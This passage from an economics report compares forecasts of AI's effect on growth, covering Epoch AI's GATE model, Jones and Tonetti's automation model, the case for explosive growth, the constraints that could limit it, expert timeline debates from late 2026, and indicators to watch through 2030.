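share of tasks AI can do = starting share + (1 − starting share) × tenfold increases so far ÷ tenfold increases needed

For example, if AI starts with 10% of tasks and full automation needs nine tenfold increases, each one adds 10 percentage points.

GATE leaves out TFP growth from sources other than AI. Without AI, growth in the model would come only from more workers and more capital, so output per person would eventually stop rising. Epoch AI chose this for simplicity and acknowledges that it may make the results too low. The omission might lower growth by a percentage point or two a year, which would make an estimate of a half-point AI effect unreliable but matters little for forecasts of very fast growth.

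Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. It passes 30%, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do roughly 50–70% of tasks. They then add three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century, but it still becomes explosive around full automation.

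Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, consider its default result of 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". The lead author, Ege Erdil, also expects much slower change.

GATE's investment figures are a good reason for caution about its forecasts. In the default version, the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. Adding the first two obstacles lowers this to about 15%. Judging by Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), actual spending on compute was closer to 0.2%. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. One likely reason for the gap is that a single planner makes every investment decision in GATE, and in the default version the planner knows in advance how automation will proceed.

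### Jones and Tonetti's model of past automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the trend from the history of automation. In their model, firms switch a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper. Productivity rises after the switch, as machines improve faster than people. The switch itself adds nothing, because the two cost the same at that moment. Across US private business, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

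Researchers asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. By its estimates, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so the share still done by people shrank by about 1.7% a year.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if automation had spread to no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower, a loss of about 1.0 of 1.2 percentage points a year. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), gives automation's share of all economic growth, a broader measure than TFP growth, as "around half".

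If AI becomes the main way firms automate, a forecast that extends the historical trend already includes most of AI's contribution, as in Jones's business-as-usual scenario. But 87% isn't an estimate of the overlap, because without AI, firms would still automate some tasks with ordinary software and machinery.

The estimate also depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half what those answers imply, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for the lost growth in that case. Changing the assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another lowers the 87% estimate to 57% or raises it above 100%.

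### The slow and fast scenarios

Jones and Tonetti use the model to project two scenarios that differ in how fast machines improve. In both, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation.

In the slow scenario, machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, and growth in income per person rises only from 2.0% to 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth, an average gain of about 0.3 percentage points a year over 40 years. That gain is small enough that any overlap with baseline forecasts could determine whether AI adds to them. The figures are also unsettled, since Jones and Tonetti put the 2060 gain at 19% in their January draft.

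In the fast scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. In slides from a May talk by Jones, these figures are higher, at 4.7%, 7.3% and 13.0%. The simulation begins around 2020, and the US economy has not grown that fast since, so the dates are already too early. The scenario is more useful for showing how growth might develop once machines start improving at that pace.

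Tasks that only people can do eventually limit growth. Suppose 5% of tasks always need people and machines do the other 95% at no cost. Output is then about 3.6 times as large, but its growth slows to the rate at which people improve at the last 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes instead. In the slow scenario, these two paths look the same for 75 years, so economists can't tell from current data which path the economy is on.

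### How much the remaining tasks hold back growth

Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks "weak links", because a shortage of one task limits the value of all the others. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how severe this is. If machines do tasks worth a share *s* of GDP perfectly and at no cost, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With their σ of 0.3, free software would raise GDP by less than 1%, since software is about 2% of the economy. Automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 19%. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, which gives a gain of more than 80% in the same formula. (GATE applies its elasticity only to tasks done by labour, so the comparison is rough.)

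Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software development, which is much closer to Jones and Tonetti's value. But this estimate covers one industry over a short period, and firms may find more ways around bottlenecks as they reorganise.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, or bottlenecks. But Potlogea and Ho found that even much tighter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration within GATE's first five years, so the speed of automation matters too. If 1.7% of the tasks people still do were automated each year, automating 30% of them would take about 21 years. At the 4% a year in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, it would take about nine. Growth in that scenario would then be about 6%, compared with more than 20% in GATE when a similar share of tasks is automated.

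### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out the main argument in a 2023 paper on explosive growth from automation. An economy can turn extra output into more machines but not quickly into more people, so a shortage of workers limits growth. If AI could do people's work, the economy could use extra output to add workers too. Potlogea and Ho explain that a larger workforce would also let the economy benefit from increasing returns to scale, where doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

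A simple calculation, without increasing returns, shows what this requires. If machines did all the work:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of output, that each dollar of capital produces about 40 cents of output a year, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Those numbers give growth of 3% a year. To reach 30% with the same investment, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year, so replacing workers is not enough unless the replacements are also cheap.

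AI chips may already be close to that. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures imply that a rack of chips earns $1.50 to $2.20 a year in rent for each dollar it costs. But this excludes running costs, and chips lose value much faster than 5% a year. Rents would fall if companies built many more data centres without finding equally valuable uses for them.

Very fast growth also requires robots. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, based on the expectation that robots will match typical workers at general physical work around 2030. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do the tasks that limit production. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing jobs such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class for several decades. Bayesian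 Investor reads their slow scenario as putting human-level general labour in the 2040s or later, and thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement. It may explain less, since the two models also give very different growth rates for similar amounts of automation.

### Energy, regulation and demand

AI cannot create land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out. Ten years of 30% growth would make the economy almost 14 times as large. If energy supply tripled in that time, each dollar of output would have to use nearly 80% less energy. Bayesian Investor also expects energy to limit growth, but only after machines have replaced most labour. In that case, energy limits might determine whether growth is 10% or 30% but do little to keep it at 2%.

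Laws can slow automation even where the technology works. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that GATE ignores regulatory, legal and social obstacles, and so leaves out the questions that matter most if AI doesn't take off suddenly. The *GATE* paper accepts part of this objection, and gives lawyers and judges as examples of occupations that regulation might protect.

A comment on *On not feeling the AGI* raises a further objection, about demand: GATE has in effect only one consumer product, so AI improves everything people buy at the same rate. But products that AI makes cheaper may take up a shrinking share of spending, as computers have since the 1990s. If output of AI-made products grows 50% a year, they add 5 percentage points to growth when they make up 10% of spending, but only 1 point when their share falls to 2%. The objection is weaker if AI and robots can make almost everything, because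 people then have little else to spend money on.

GATE also omits things that would speed up growth, including AI's effect on research outside computing. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth will or won't happen. The objections support that conclusion better than they support ruling out explosive growth.

### The November 2026 forecasts

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away.

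Patel argues mainly that AI research resembles the mathematics AI has recently mastered, because it consists largely of well-defined problems whose results researchers can check. Patel also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of the company's own use of AI.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research without more computing power. Erdil's 2040 date is much earlier than the one implied by *Summary of Epoch's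 AI timelines podcast*, which reported a wait of 30–35 years or more.

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how fast GDP will grow, and someone who accepts Patel's date could still expect weak links to delay the economic gains. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also argues that current systems can't automate all white-collar work because they lack basic abilities to learn.

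Even so, the dates matter for a forecast that ends in 2036. Superintelligence in 2030 would leave six years for it to affect growth, but full automation in 2040 would come after the forecast ends. An official forecast meant to show the middle outcome, as CBO's is, could leave out very fast growth even if the forecasters consider it possible.

### Observations that could settle the question

Several of these disagreements should be easier to judge by about 2030. The thresholds in the table are rough, but they follow from the models and forecasts above.

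| What to watch | Continued trend | Very fast growth | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing power | Around 1% of world output | Several per cent and rising quickly | 2028–2029 |
| AI research | People still direct most of it | AI does all of it, and progress speeds up sharply | By the end of 2029 |
| Robots | Reliable only at simple tasks | Match typical workers at most physical work | Around 2030 |
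| US growth per person, three-year average | 2–2.5% | Above 4% and rising | 2030, with data in early 2031 |

Investment should rise first, because companies in GATE build computing capacity before it produces much output. In the model, this investment may exceed 10% of world output. Morgan Stanley expected the five largest cloud companies to spend $800 billion in 2026, which is less than 1% of world output. If spending kept growing at the rate Morgan Stanley forecast for 2027, it would not reach 10% until the mid-2030s. High spending alone would be weak evidence that very fast growth is coming, since investors can be wrong.

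Progress in robotics is a better test of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti. Erdil predicts that by next year AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Success would be consistent with both slow and fast growth, but failure would make general-purpose robots by 2030 much less likely.

The share of tasks that firms have automated would be a more direct measure, but it changes too slowly. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023, and Jones and Tonetti's two initial automation rates would reduce that to about 17% or 14% in 2030. ChatGPT's estimates are probably not accurate enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

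GDP is the most direct evidence of AI's effect on growth, but it takes the longest to arrive. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will fall within about 1.7 percentage points of its central forecast. If errors in different years are unrelated, averaging over three years narrows that margin to about 1 point. Growth of 6% would still stand out clearly, but a gain of 0.2 or 0.5 point would be too small to distinguish from forecast error. GDP data up to 2030 could therefore rule out the fastest scenarios without showing whether AI had added anything to the trend.
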